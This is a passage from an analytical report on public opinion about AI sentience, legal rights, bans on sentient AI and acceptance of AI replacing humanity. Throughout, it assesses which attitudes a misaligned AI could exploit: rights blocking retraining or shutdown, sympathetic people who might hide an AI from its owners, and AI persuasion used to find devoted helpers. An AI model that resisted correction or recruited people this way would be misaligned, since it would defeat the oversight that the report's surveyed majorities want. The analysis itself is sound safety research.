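| People born within 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People living after that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
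| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |

Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and standing, and only corporations scored lower on the level of protection people wanted. Respondents had to assume the AI could feel and still ranked it below rivers and forests, so they evidently did not think the ability to feel is enough for legal status.

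Martínez and Winter point out that people wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had (an average of 50 out of 100, compared with 24), and suggest that the public may see it as neglected. That may be reading too much into the scale, since people with no particular view might also average 50 by choosing the middle. The 24 suggests that many respondents were guessing, because the law gives AI systems almost no protection for their own sake.

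Respondents wanted corporations to have slightly less protection than sentient AIs, yet were far more willing to let corporations sue and to count them as "persons". They treated legal status and sympathy as separate. Corporations have legal status because it is useful for them to sign contracts and answer for their debts. AI systems could gain legal personhood for the same kind of reason, without public sympathy.

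The question about "persons" is also easy to misread, because it asked whether a category *includes* persons, and a union does, since its members are people. This may be why three in four respondents said yes for unions and only about half for animals. Martínez and Winter also mention a survey of more than 500 law professors at leading US schools, in which just over 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. They conclude that lawyers and the public probably understand the word differently.

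Participants in the Martínez and Winter and Dreksler studies came from Prolific, which matters for comparisons with AIMS. When Pauketat and colleagues ran AIMS on both Prolific and the usual panels in 2024, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific users had less moral concern for AI, and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. If the gap also existed in earlier years, a sample like the one in AIMS would have shown somewhat more support for sentient AI than the table above does.

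There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Martínez and Winter cite earlier surveys in Japan, China and Thailand in which, as in the United States, only a minority favoured legal rights for robots. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025, most of them in Europe. They recruited a convenience sample through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of Europeans hold any view.

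About half of Loakman and Lin's respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will be capable of thought or consciousness. Among the practitioners, 42% strongly rejected the claim that AI will ever need protections like human rights, 17% rejected it less firmly and 21% were neutral. The remaining fifth, about 15 people, agreed to some extent. Some members of the public also agreed. Someone could predict that AI will eventually need protections without wanting anything to change now.

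*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what proportion of citizens will believe that digital minds (computer systems that have subjective experience) should have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. The median of the 50 answers was 30%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 25 percentage points.

Some of them expected more support if AI makes everyone richer, because people with plenty may find it easier to share, or if many people fall in love with digital minds. Others expected resistance from people who would lose power, or from the same prejudices that once denied marginalised groups civil liberties. Their median is close to the 33 to 38% of Americans who already support personhood or legal rights for an AI if it is sentient.

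### How concern and fear go together

Many people who want sentient AIs treated well are also afraid of them. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people.

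Concern for AI suffering and seeing AI as a threat can have the same source. An AI that can suffer has something to lose and may fight to keep it, so a respondent who takes the suffering seriously has a reason to take the threat seriously too. Alternatively, people may treat subjective experience as a sign of ability, as most of Dreksler's public respondents did for the work of a therapist or a judge. They may then see an AI that has experiences as more powerful.

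Fear of AI in general is also widespread, and the evidence doesn't come only from opt-in panels. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. The pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file, and live interviewers questioned most respondents by telephone.

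Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose across the AIMS surveys, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The total rise is about twice what chance would be likely to produce, although the increase from 2023 to 2024 could be noise.

People can support a ban on sentient AI and still want any that exist to be treated well. Pauketat and colleagues group the cautious items in the AIMS survey with policies that people might support for the benefit of sentient AIs, since a being that is never created can't suffer.

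There is some evidence against that interpretation. In the 2021 round, people who were more cautious about AI development tended to have less concern for future sentient AIs. Many supporters of a ban are probably thinking of their own safety. Even so, the two majorities in 2023 were large enough that many people must have both respected sentient AIs and wanted to ban them.

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues worried that fear of AI might reduce moral concern for it. The public felt significantly more threatened by AI than in 2021. Over the same period, belief that sentient AIs deserve respect fell slightly, as did support for standards to protect their welfare, but neither decline was statistically significant. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI did not fall, and it rose significantly for animal-like companion robots. Pauketat and colleagues compared this with the position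 of farm animals, whose feelings people acknowledge without giving them much protection.

### Why one survey found 66% for a ban and another 31%

AIMS found that 66% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI in late 2024. About six months earlier, in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Both surveys polled American adults, and support is very unlikely to have doubled in half a year.

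The choice of panel accounts for 9 points of the 35-point gap. On Prolific, the panel Dreksler and colleagues used, AIMS found only 57% support for a ban.

The answer scale explains another part of the gap between the surveys. Dreksler's respondents chose from five answers, including a neutral one that AIMS doesn't offer, or could say "I don't know". On a government ban, 28% of the public chose neutral or "I don't know". Counting only the people who took a side, as AIMS does, support rises from 31% to 31/(31 + 41), or 43%. This is approximate, because some of the neutral respondents would have taken a side if there had been no neutral option.

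The remaining 14 points or so probably come from the statement itself. Dreksler's respondents also judged whether *developers* should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 41% agreed while 31% disagreed. Leaving out the undecided again puts agreement at 57%, the same as in AIMS on the same panel. People who want developers to hold back do not necessarily want the government to force them to. The AIMS item also proposes a global ban, which avoids the objection that one country would restrict itself while others went ahead.

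The definitions may matter as well. The AIMS definition mentions suffering, which gives people a reason to prevent sentience. Dreksler's also covers an AI that only sees and hears, which seems to give people little reason to support a ban.

In Dreksler's survey, 66% of the public wanted immediate regulation, and 70% disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems. 85% wanted developers to put safeguards in place now, though the statement didn't specify what the safeguards were for. Each person rated a random seven of the fourteen statements, so only about 400 members of the public rated each one, and the margin of error on each figure is roughly 5 points. A government ban was much less acceptable to the researchers, 66% of whom disagreed with it.

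Both results can be true. Most Americans agree with a proposed ban on sentient AI, but fewer than half choose a government ban when offered a neutral option. The broad support for regulation looks more dependable than either figure for a ban.

### Rights that would limit human control

Most of the rights that majorities support would leave people in control of AI. A developer can treat an AI with respect, and obey a law against cruelty to it, while still retraining it, switching it off or making it work. A misaligned AI would gain most from rights that stopped developers from doing those three things.

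Developers correct a misbehaving AI largely by training it further, which changes it without asking for its consent. In the 2023 AIMS data, 45.2% agreed that reprogramming a sentient AI without its consent is wrong, and 29.7% agreed about AIs in general. Taken literally, these answers mean that nearly half of respondents with an opinion would object to the usual way of fixing a dangerous AI if they thought it was sentient.

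Probably few of them meant that. The statement gives no reason for the reprogramming, and a person who reads it without context may picture something like brainwashing. Similarly, most people think it is wrong to medicate an adult without consent, but many of them accept an exception for a patient who is a danger to others. AIMS respondents who agreed with the statement may have meant a general rule with similar exceptions. The 45% is best read as the share who need a good reason before they accept reprogramming, and preventing harm to humans is a very good reason.

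A right to stay switched on would resemble a right to life. The nearest of Dreksler's categories is computing rights, which include access to energy and maintenance and which 49% of the public supported for an AI with subjective experience. However, someone who thinks an AI is owed electricity may still think people can shut it down. Self-development, which belongs to the same category, would weaken control more, because an AI with that right could presumably change itself in ways its developers did not choose.

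Standing to sue could protect an AI from retraining and shutdown, because a judge hearing a case brought by the AI, or by a person acting for it, could order the developer to wait. Martínez and Winter found that 35% of Americans would let sentient AI bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. That wording makes it easy to say yes, and a respondent could have been thinking of a claim for damages after vandalism.

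A right to refuse work is a form of autonomy, which was among the least popular rights in Dreksler's survey. The June 2026 poll gives more direct evidence. In it, 77% of voters wanted AI always to be a tool controlled by humans, which in effect rejects a right to refuse work or to resist being reprogrammed or switched off. That leaves at most 23% who might support these rights, and about half of those weren't sure. The question did not stipulate that the AI could feel, and support for a right to refuse work would probably be higher if it had.

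Accountability, the most popular kind of duty, could strengthen or weaken human control of AI. People who want to hold an AI responsible for what it does presumably want to be able to stop and correct it. But a company could use an AI's legal responsibility to escape its own, by arguing that the AI made the decision. A developer that escaped responsibility this way would have less reason to keep its AI under control.

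Developers can also affect how often the public hears an AI ask for rights. Some experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected companies to train their systems not to express a desire for them, which would reduce the pressure for reform. Such training reprograms an AI without its consent, and 45% of AIMS respondents with an opinion would call that wrong if the AI were sentient, though they might never learn that it had happened.

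## Acceptance of AI replacing humans

Someone who wants the law to protect a suffering AI may still want humans to run the world. That person might hide an AI system from its owners but return it on learning that it planned to displace people. Someone who thinks AI should replace humanity would not have that reason to return it. Support for replacement would probably be more useful to a misaligned AI than sympathy or belief in its feelings, but pollsters have hardly measured it.

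Polls and news stories use "replacement" for AI taking over people's jobs, friendships, romances or decisions, as well as for AI replacing humanity itself. Only someone who approves of AI replacing humanity accepts a world without human control, and most of the data concerns jobs, companions and decisions.

### Jobs, companions and decisions

In an online Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 US adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Unemployment was 4.2% the month before, so job losses on that scale had not yet happened.

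The other 29% are not necessarily sympathetic to an AI takeover. Someone who isn't worried about jobs may expect new kinds of work to appear, or may expect the government to tax AI companies and send everyone a cheque, which depends on humans staying in charge.

Two-thirds of respondents in the same poll worried that people would drop relationships with other people in favour of AI companions. The question was about what others will do, so someone who spends his own evenings with a chatbot could easily share the worry. Preferring a chatbot to dating is a choice about private life, and a person who makes it may become loyal to that one product without wanting AI to govern anybody.

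When Reuters and Ipsos asked about using AI to determine the target of a military strike, 48% said the government should never do it, 24% said the government should allow it, and 28% weren't sure. Even the 24% were only approving of a government using AI. A general who lets software pick targets can take the job back the next day, whereas humanity could not undo its replacement by AI.

People interviewed about AI sometimes mention both the fear of losing their jobs to it and the fear of being killed by it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If he told a pollster that he was very concerned about AI replacing people, nobody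 could tell which fear he meant.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who now works on AI for healthcare, argues in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that replacing human workers could lead to human extinction. He expects companies to automate one industry after another until machines can run a whole economy without people. Humans would then die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict, because nothing in that economy would depend on keeping them alive. This could happen without public support for human extinction, as long as people tolerated each new step of automation.

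If Critch is right, polls showing that people tolerate automation would be some evidence of how replacement might happen, but not of whether people accept it. Buying from an automated factory does not mean agreeing to human extinction.

### Has anyone asked the question directly?

No representative survey of the public or AI researchers appears to have asked whether it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Surveys have asked researchers related questions, but only about what they expect to happen.

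The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each participant saw one of three similar questions. One asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third asked about it happening within 100 years. Researchers who dread this outcome and those who welcome it could give the same probability, so the answers don't measure acceptance.

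The questionnaire also asked participants how good or bad they expected the long-run effects of AI to be for humanity, and it gave human extinction as an example of the worst category. Treating extinction as among the worst outcomes is sensible for nearly everyone, but it leaves no obvious place for a researcher who thinks a future of flourishing machines and no humans would be good. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future. Wanting faster progress is weak evidence that someone accepts AI replacing humans, since many people want it because they hope for new medicines.

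The word "disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Some people who work on these risks don't count it as disempowerment if humans deliberately hand the future to a successor, or if human preferences continue to shape events after today's humans are gone. Anyone who reads the question that way will give a lower probability, because their definition excludes some of the outcomes they expect. A low number could therefore come from someone who thinks AI will never take over, or from someone who expects it to and approves.

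### Informal estimates

Critch calls the acceptance of machines as a successor species "successionism". He expects 1 to 10% of humans to "gradually and willfully tolerate the dehumanization of the global economy", gaining power as they do so, until they too are dead and replaced. Of about eight billion people, that would be 80 million to 800 million.

The figure is his own guess. He didn't survey anyone to get it, and it is a forecast of what people will put up with once the process is under way, so it can't be read as the share who hold the view now. His other numbers are equally personal. He puts the chance of human extinction from losing control of early advanced systems at about 35%, and adds another 50% for extinction through the gradual route, which makes 85% by 2050. (He also says that 80% of that 50% comes to 44%. It comes to 40%, which gives some idea of how rough these figures are.)

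His argument does not require many successionists. He thinks people willing to let machines run things will gain wealth and influence by doing so, which a poll that counts everyone equally would miss. A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* disagrees, arguing that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter thinks the problem is more likely to be a lack of agreement that extinction is coming, and on how to prevent it, than a lack of opposition.

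The two accounts differ mainly on whether owners gain a competitive advantage by accepting the replacement of humans. If firms that cut humans out reliably beat firms that don't, power drifts towards owners who don't mind doing so, whatever most people think. But if voters can see this happening and stop it, the majority's view decides the outcome.

People in online discussions say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity, but this figure doesn't seem to come from a survey. If it comes from someone's conversations with colleagues, it describes only the colleagues that person talks to, and people with startling opinions are easier to remember. Another commenter under Critch's post mentions having met people who feel that humanity is worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future, in which technology carries intelligence beyond the human body. Anecdotes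 like this show that such people exist, but not whether they are one in ten or one in a thousand.

### What the nearest AIMS items can show

AIMS has no question about AI replacing humans, but it has several related ones, and it is easy to read too much into the answers to all of them. These questions cover whether AI should be subservient to humans, whether AI counts for less than humans because of what it is made of, whether to allow mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer), and whether to ban human-AI hybrids.

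The question about subservience is the most informative. Anyone who thinks AI should be subservient to humans has rejected AI rule, so agreement is good evidence that a respondent doesn't accept AI replacing humans. Disagreement is much harder to interpret. A respondent may dislike the word "subservient" or picture humans and AIs as partners, and few people who reject a master-servant relationship want AI to be the master.

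The item about material measures whether people think a mind's worth depends on what it is made of. Someone who thinks silicon minds matter exactly as much as biological ones can still object to AIs replacing humans, just as most people think Danes and Norwegians matter equally without concluding that it would be fine for Danes to replace Norwegians. However, someone who thinks AIs count for less because of their material has a strong reason to reject replacement. So answers to this item could rule people out as supporters of replacement, but couldn't show that anyone supports it.

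People disagree about uploading for reasons that have little to do with AI. AIMS counts an uploaded person as an AI, while supporters of uploading see that person as still human. One commenter under Critch's post expects digital humans to take over from enhanced biological ones after a few years, while most people stay as they are and become something like wards of the state, but also says it isn't necessary to sacrifice humanity. A survey could record that view as acceptance of AI rule or as a plan for keeping humans in control, depending on whether the question called uploaded people AIs or humans.

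Poll questions about banning hybrids have the same problem, along with others. Some people who support a ban find hybrids disgusting, or fear that only the rich will get the upgrades. Some who oppose a ban are thinking of a brain implant that helps a paralysed patient to move. These answers don't measure whether people would accept AI replacing humans.

### The majority for human control

The polls from autumn 2026 instead asked how much people want humans to stay in charge. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on human control. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% thought AI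 was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

Because the AP-NORC question is about government, the remaining fifth includes people who want human control but don't trust the federal government to provide it. It must also include some who called control "somewhat" important. So the share unconcerned about losing control is well below a fifth.

In Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

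Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). The two results are consistent because the Quinnipiac option was a conditional pause, which is much easier to support than a permanent end to AI.

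These polls followed a month of alarm about AI, so the answers may be more fearful than they would have been at a quieter time. In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, often at 10%, 20% or more.

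The alarm probably explains only part of the concern. About half of the voters in the Fox News poll were already highly concerned in early March about AI taking control. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

A comparison over a longer period suggests that concern has risen. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined share was 46%, against 73% in the Quinnipiac poll, and the share who were very concerned doubled. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but wording could explain some of it. Quinnipiac asked about AI that could "potentially threaten" survival, which is a much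 milder prospect than the end of the human race. In 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust the companies seem to want rules for them rather than an alliance with AI, since 86% support independent standards and AP-NORC's respondents want the government to keep AI under human control. In principle, distrust of the companies could still lead people to side with AI, as it did for a Salon writer who imagined an alliance with AI against "techno-oligarchs".

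### Expecting replacement and welcoming it

People can expect an outcome without wanting it. Critch, for example, thinks it 85% likely that everyone will be dead by 2050, and he works to increase the 15% chance that they won't be because "other futures do not have me or my human friends or family" in them. In a survey about how likely AI is to replace humanity, he would appear among the people most convinced that it will.

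Questions about concern make it even harder to tell who accepts replacement, because concern depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. As a rough model, concern is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its badness, which runs from 0 for somebody who wouldn't mind to 100 for the worst thing imaginable. A woman who gives AI takeover a 1% chance and rates its badness at 100 scores 1. A man who gives it a 90% chance and rates its badness at 1 scores 0.9. Both would tell Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned, but only the man accepts replacement.

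Quinnipiac's results put a rough limit on how many people resemble the man. The poll found 25% unconcerned about human survival, but only 7% thought guardrails for AI unimportant, and about 2% gave no opinion. So at most about 9% were unconcerned and didn't call guardrails important, and at least 16% were unconcerned but wanted guardrails anyway. A person who welcomed replacement would have little reason to want them, except perhaps against human misuse.

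Most of the 9% probably have ordinary reasons, such as disliking regulation or thinking the whole subject is hype. The 8% in the AP-NORC poll who think AI development is too slow are a similar mixture, and presumably include anyone eager for machines to take over. Neither figure is an estimate of successionism, but they make it hard to believe that more than a few per cent of Americans hold the view, and the true share may be far below 1%. But a person might hope for a peaceful handover to AI in the distant future and still be very concerned about a violent one next year, and the polls would count that person with the worried majority.

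People who expect AI to replace humans could also come to accept it over time. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people find it painful to think about AI progress and its risks together, which makes them receptive to ideologies that ease the discomfort. If replacement is coming, it is more comfortable to believe that it is desirable, heroic, or at least inevitable. He expects cultural evolution to produce versions of this idea that spread well.

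The mechanism is plausible, since people often make peace with things they can't change. If Kulveit is right, acceptance should grow fastest among those who think replacement is certain. Testing this would require asking the same people, more than once, both how likely they think replacement is and how they would feel about it, and no poll has yet done this. Quinnipiac's figures give some reason to doubt that resignation has spread far, because people who think the outcome is inevitable have little reason to want guardrails.

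A direct question would also have to specify what happens to the humans. People might accept a future in which humanity dwindles over thousands of years while AI carries on human art and science, but reject one in which AI kills everybody in a week. Their answers might depend on whether the AI is conscious, since someone who could accept being replaced by conscious AI may be horrified by a universe full of machines that feel nothing. A single agree-disagree statement wouldn't distinguish between these views, so a few per cent of agreement would be hard to interpret.

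Even committed successionists, who want AI to replace humans, attach conditions. The AI market researcher Dan Faggella organises symposia on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. At one in New York, he told a speaker who opposed the idea that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Successionists like these think it wrong to hold back machines that may become our moral superiors, which commits them to helping an AI they judge worthy. An AI that wanted to cover the planet in server farms for some pointless goal would have to convince them that it was worthy.

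## Who holds these views and what changes them

Committed successionists are too rare to study with an ordinary poll, but people who think today's AI is sentient, or who want AI to have rights, are numerous enough to compare by age, race, politics and experience with AI. Age makes the clearest difference. Anthis and colleagues report that 25.6% of AIMS respondents aged 18 to 35 thought some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 and over.

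One round of AIMS includes roughly 330 people under 35 and 450 over 55. The margin of error is about 5 points for the younger group and 3 for the older one, so a 15-point gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Age, race and party

Support for AI rights shows a similar gap. In the June 2026 poll that made voters choose between rights and human control, 21% of those aged 18 to 29 and 24% of Black respondents said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, compared with 11% of all voters, according to The Center Square.

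The published breakdown doesn't give the size of each age or racial group. If Black respondents made up 12% of the sample, their share of US adults, there were about 310 of them, and the margin of error is about 5 points before weighting, which would widen it. Support among Black voters is therefore almost certainly above the national figure, but it may not be higher than support among young voters. Black Americans are also younger on average than white Americans, so part of the racial difference may be due to age. Checking this would require the pollsters to publish older Black voters' answers.

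Young people are the most likely to support AI rights, but most supporters are over 30. If people under 30 make up about 15% of registered voters, they supply about 3 of the 11 percentage points of overall support, and support among older voters must average about 9% to supply the rest. Most voters want human control even in the most supportive group, Black respondents, of whom 62% said AI should only be a tool and 14% weren't sure.

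Support for eventual AI rights hardly varies by party. It was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, and 12% among voters who lean towards neither party. With about a thousand respondents from each main party, the survey would probably have detected a real gap of more than 3 points. That is unusual for an American political question, and the reason may be that neither party has taken a side. Voters often follow their party on matters they have thought little about, so a gap could open quickly if either party took one.

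### What the regressions add

A table of percentages can't separate traits that go together, such as youth and frequent use of chatbots, so researchers use regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with one trait among people who are alike on the others. For example, a regression can compare younger and older respondents of the same sex, income and politics.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, ran such an analysis on the supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 adults. They built eight indices, each averaging a person's answers to several related questions. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of the eight.

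This is weaker evidence about sympathy for AI than it sounds. Five of the indices measure caution, perceived risk, perceived threat, trust and positive emotions. Only three measure whether people see a mind in language models, care about their possible suffering, or object to mistreating AIs. A trait could predict the first five without being related to any of these three. That would also explain how politics can matter in the regressions even though the parties agree about rights. The team corrected for the number of tests but had not preregistered this analysis, so some of the links may still be due to chance.

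The 2021 survey is more relevant because its regressions covered moral consideration of sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues report that, among people's circumstances and habits, the strongest predictors were a vegan diet and greater exposure to stories and information about AI. Age and gender were also consistent predictors, while race, religiosity, education, income, region and politics predicted only some outcomes.

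The vegan result is plausible, since people who avoid animal products for the animals' sake already extend moral concern beyond humans. But vegans made up only 0.5% of the late 2024 AIMS sample, or five or six people. If their share was similar in the 2021 sample, one of that sample's strongest predictors depends on about six people, and two or three unusual answers could have produced it.

People also showed more moral consideration for AI if they believed that artificial things can have spirits, tended to see human qualities in technology, or had little prejudice against minds not made of carbon. These links are unsurprising, and they describe the attitude more than they explain it, because someone who says that a car has moods is already close to saying that a chatbot has feelings.

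### Does using AI lead people to see a mind in it?

According to The Next Web (2026), the Pew Research Center found in February that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Polls show no matching rise in the belief that AI is sentient.

In the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI see more mind in it and feel more moral concern for it. However, the 2023 supplement's measure of exposure averages how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch anything about it, including films, comics and news. Someone who has never used ChatGPT but watches a lot of science fiction can score the same as someone who uses it at work every day.

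The wording of the interaction question is also a problem. Respondents say how often they deal with devices "that respond to you and that can choose their own behavior". Someone who thinks a chatbot merely predicts text might not count it, and so would report less interaction than an equally frequent user who thinks it makes choices. This wording may account for part of the link between exposure and mind perception.

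Findings conflict on whether owning an AI device is related to people's views. In the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues found that ownership had no significant effect on moral consideration, while exposure to narratives predicted five of the six indices. Anthis and colleagues analysed the 2021 and 2023 data together and found that owning AI devices and consuming AI-related content were the strongest predictors of people's views. They caution against treating either as a cause.

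The AIMS panels show that a population with many more AI users can have fewer believers in AI sentience. In late 2024, 64% of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. Yet the Prolific respondents gave AI a lower average score for mind (40.6 out of 100, compared with 45.6), and fewer of them thought sentient AI existed. Pauketat and colleagues calculate that their greater exposure should have raised their scores, so something else about them must have outweighed it.

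Heavy users, whose views matter most for this question, are hard to study in general surveys because there are so few of them. In the sample of the public that Dreksler and colleagues recruited in 2024, 56 people (7.4%) used generative AI more than once a day. If a fifth of them thought AI was conscious, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, given the margin of error. Users of companion apps are rarer still. The Pew survey found that 3% of US adults had used Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters, and many of those may only have tried it once.

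A correlation between use and belief could mean that either one encourages the other, or that something else produces both. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis found that people who call themselves science fiction fans feel more positive about AI and are more concerned about how people treat it. Such people may well be early users too. Loneliness might also produce both use and belief.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else for several weeks, and ask both groups the same questions before and after. The trend in national polls can't separate them. If using a chatbot made a person 10 points more likely to call AI conscious, a rise in use from 33% to 49% of adults would add only 1.6 points to the national figure, which most polls would miss. The flat trend in AIMS and YouGov's surveys therefore rules out a very large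 effect of ordinary use, but not a modest one.

### Texts, videos and petitions that change people's answers

Experiments on wording and presentation show that people's answers change fairly easily. In their 2020 study of eleven possible rights for machines, Lima and colleagues gave some participants short texts before asking for their views. Support rose after people read about non-human entities that already have rights, or corrections of myths about the proposal to give machines legal status. The first kind of text probably works because many people take "rights" to mean "human rights". Someone who learns that companies have rights may realise that a robot could have some rights without being able to vote.

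That is a change in what people think the proposal means. The gain in support should last as long as people remember the point, but it doesn't make them like robots more. It is also of little use to a misaligned AI, because people who accept machine rights modeled on company law are thinking of contracts and liability.

How AI is presented can also affect how much mind people see in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Allison Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as intentions and memory, than the other groups did. A second study with 604 people gave the same result.

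Participants were randomly assigned to the videos, so the video must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured beliefs right after viewing, and believing that a model has memory or intentions is not the same as believing that it suffers. The result is mainly relevant to advertising, because companies that sell chatbots as friends present them in much the same way as the video did, and their customers see the message every day.

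The overall framing of a questionnaire may also affect answers. The main AIMS survey presents AI as a moral subject, whereas the 2023 supplement focused on risk and safety and dropped the word "sentient" from many items. Support for legal rights was 11 points lower in the supplement, and the missing word may not be the only reason. Some respondents had just answered questions about human extinction, which may have made them less sympathetic to AI. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis designed the two surveys partly to compare the framings.

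The experiment most relevant to a misaligned AI would have a machine argue for its own rights. Anthis and colleagues describe an early version by Spence and colleagues, from 2018, in which either a robot or a human asked people to sign a petition for robot rights. People were more likely to support it if they had favourable attitudes to robots, had dealt with robots before, and found the petitioner credible. Modern chatbots can answer objections, remember what matters to the person they are talking to and keep going for weeks, whereas a robot in 2018 could do little more than recite its request.

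Today's AI is very persuasive on other subjects. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher.

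An AI would probably have less success asking people to support AI rights. A request to donate to a good cause appeals to a value the listener already holds, whereas 77% of American voters start out wanting AI to remain a tool. The AI would also be asking for something for itself, and listeners tend to discount a plea from someone who stands to gain. News stories about AI systems that deceive people would give them another reason for doubt. Helping an AI could carry much more risk than making a single donation, since someone who hid a server from its owner could lose their job or go to prison.

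On the other hand, a plea can have an average effect close to zero and still make one listener in a thousand devoted to the AI. An AI that talks to millions of people would have many chances to find such listeners. Experiments with several hundred participants are too small to measure responses that rare.

### Mind, concern and threat from 2021 to 2024

Nationally, the AIMS index of mind perception rose between 2021 and 2023 and had fallen back by late 2024. In 2021 respondents rated existing AI at 62.7 out of 100 for analytic thought, 51.4 for rationality, 34.3 for emotions and 33.7 for feelings, an average of 45.5. The same average was about 48.6 in 2023 and 45.6 in late 2024.

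Pauketat and colleagues found the rise between 2021 and 2023 statistically significant, and attribute it especially to higher ratings of AI's analytic thinking. This fits the release of ChatGPT, which gave people an obvious reason to rate AI's reasoning more highly but much less reason to think it had feelings. The fall by 2024 also looks too large to be chance, given how widely answers vary, although the 2024 average is unweighted and the earlier ones are weighted. Perhaps chatbots impressed people most when they were new. Three rounds are too few to say whether the fall will continue.

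Average moral concern for AI barely changed over a year and a half of news about AI, from about 2.95 in 2023 to 2.94 in 2024. It varied far more between kinds of AI, with 2021 averages ranging from 2.46 for video game characters to 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains.

Perceived threat from AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023 and stood at 4.72 in late 2024. The index averages responses to three statements, that AI may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with "no opinion" counted as 4. The average American is therefore a little short of "somewhat agree". On the same scale, support for policies and campaigns on behalf of sentient AIs averaged 3.81, slightly below neutral, and caution about developing sentient AI and similar technologies averaged 4.82.

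People who fear AI also tend to sympathize with it less. In the 2023 supplement, respondents who saw more risk and threat in AI saw less mind in language models, trusted AI less and cared less about its treatment. Those who cared more about its treatment were more likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AIs. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis call for experiments to test whether fear reduces concern. The influence could run the other way, if people who like AI find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

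In 2021, 80% of people agreed that AI should be subservient to humans, and this view was not clearly related to either attitude. The sympathetic minority must therefore include many people who expect AI to obey, and they would be poor recruits for a misaligned AI.

### Young adults are turning against AI

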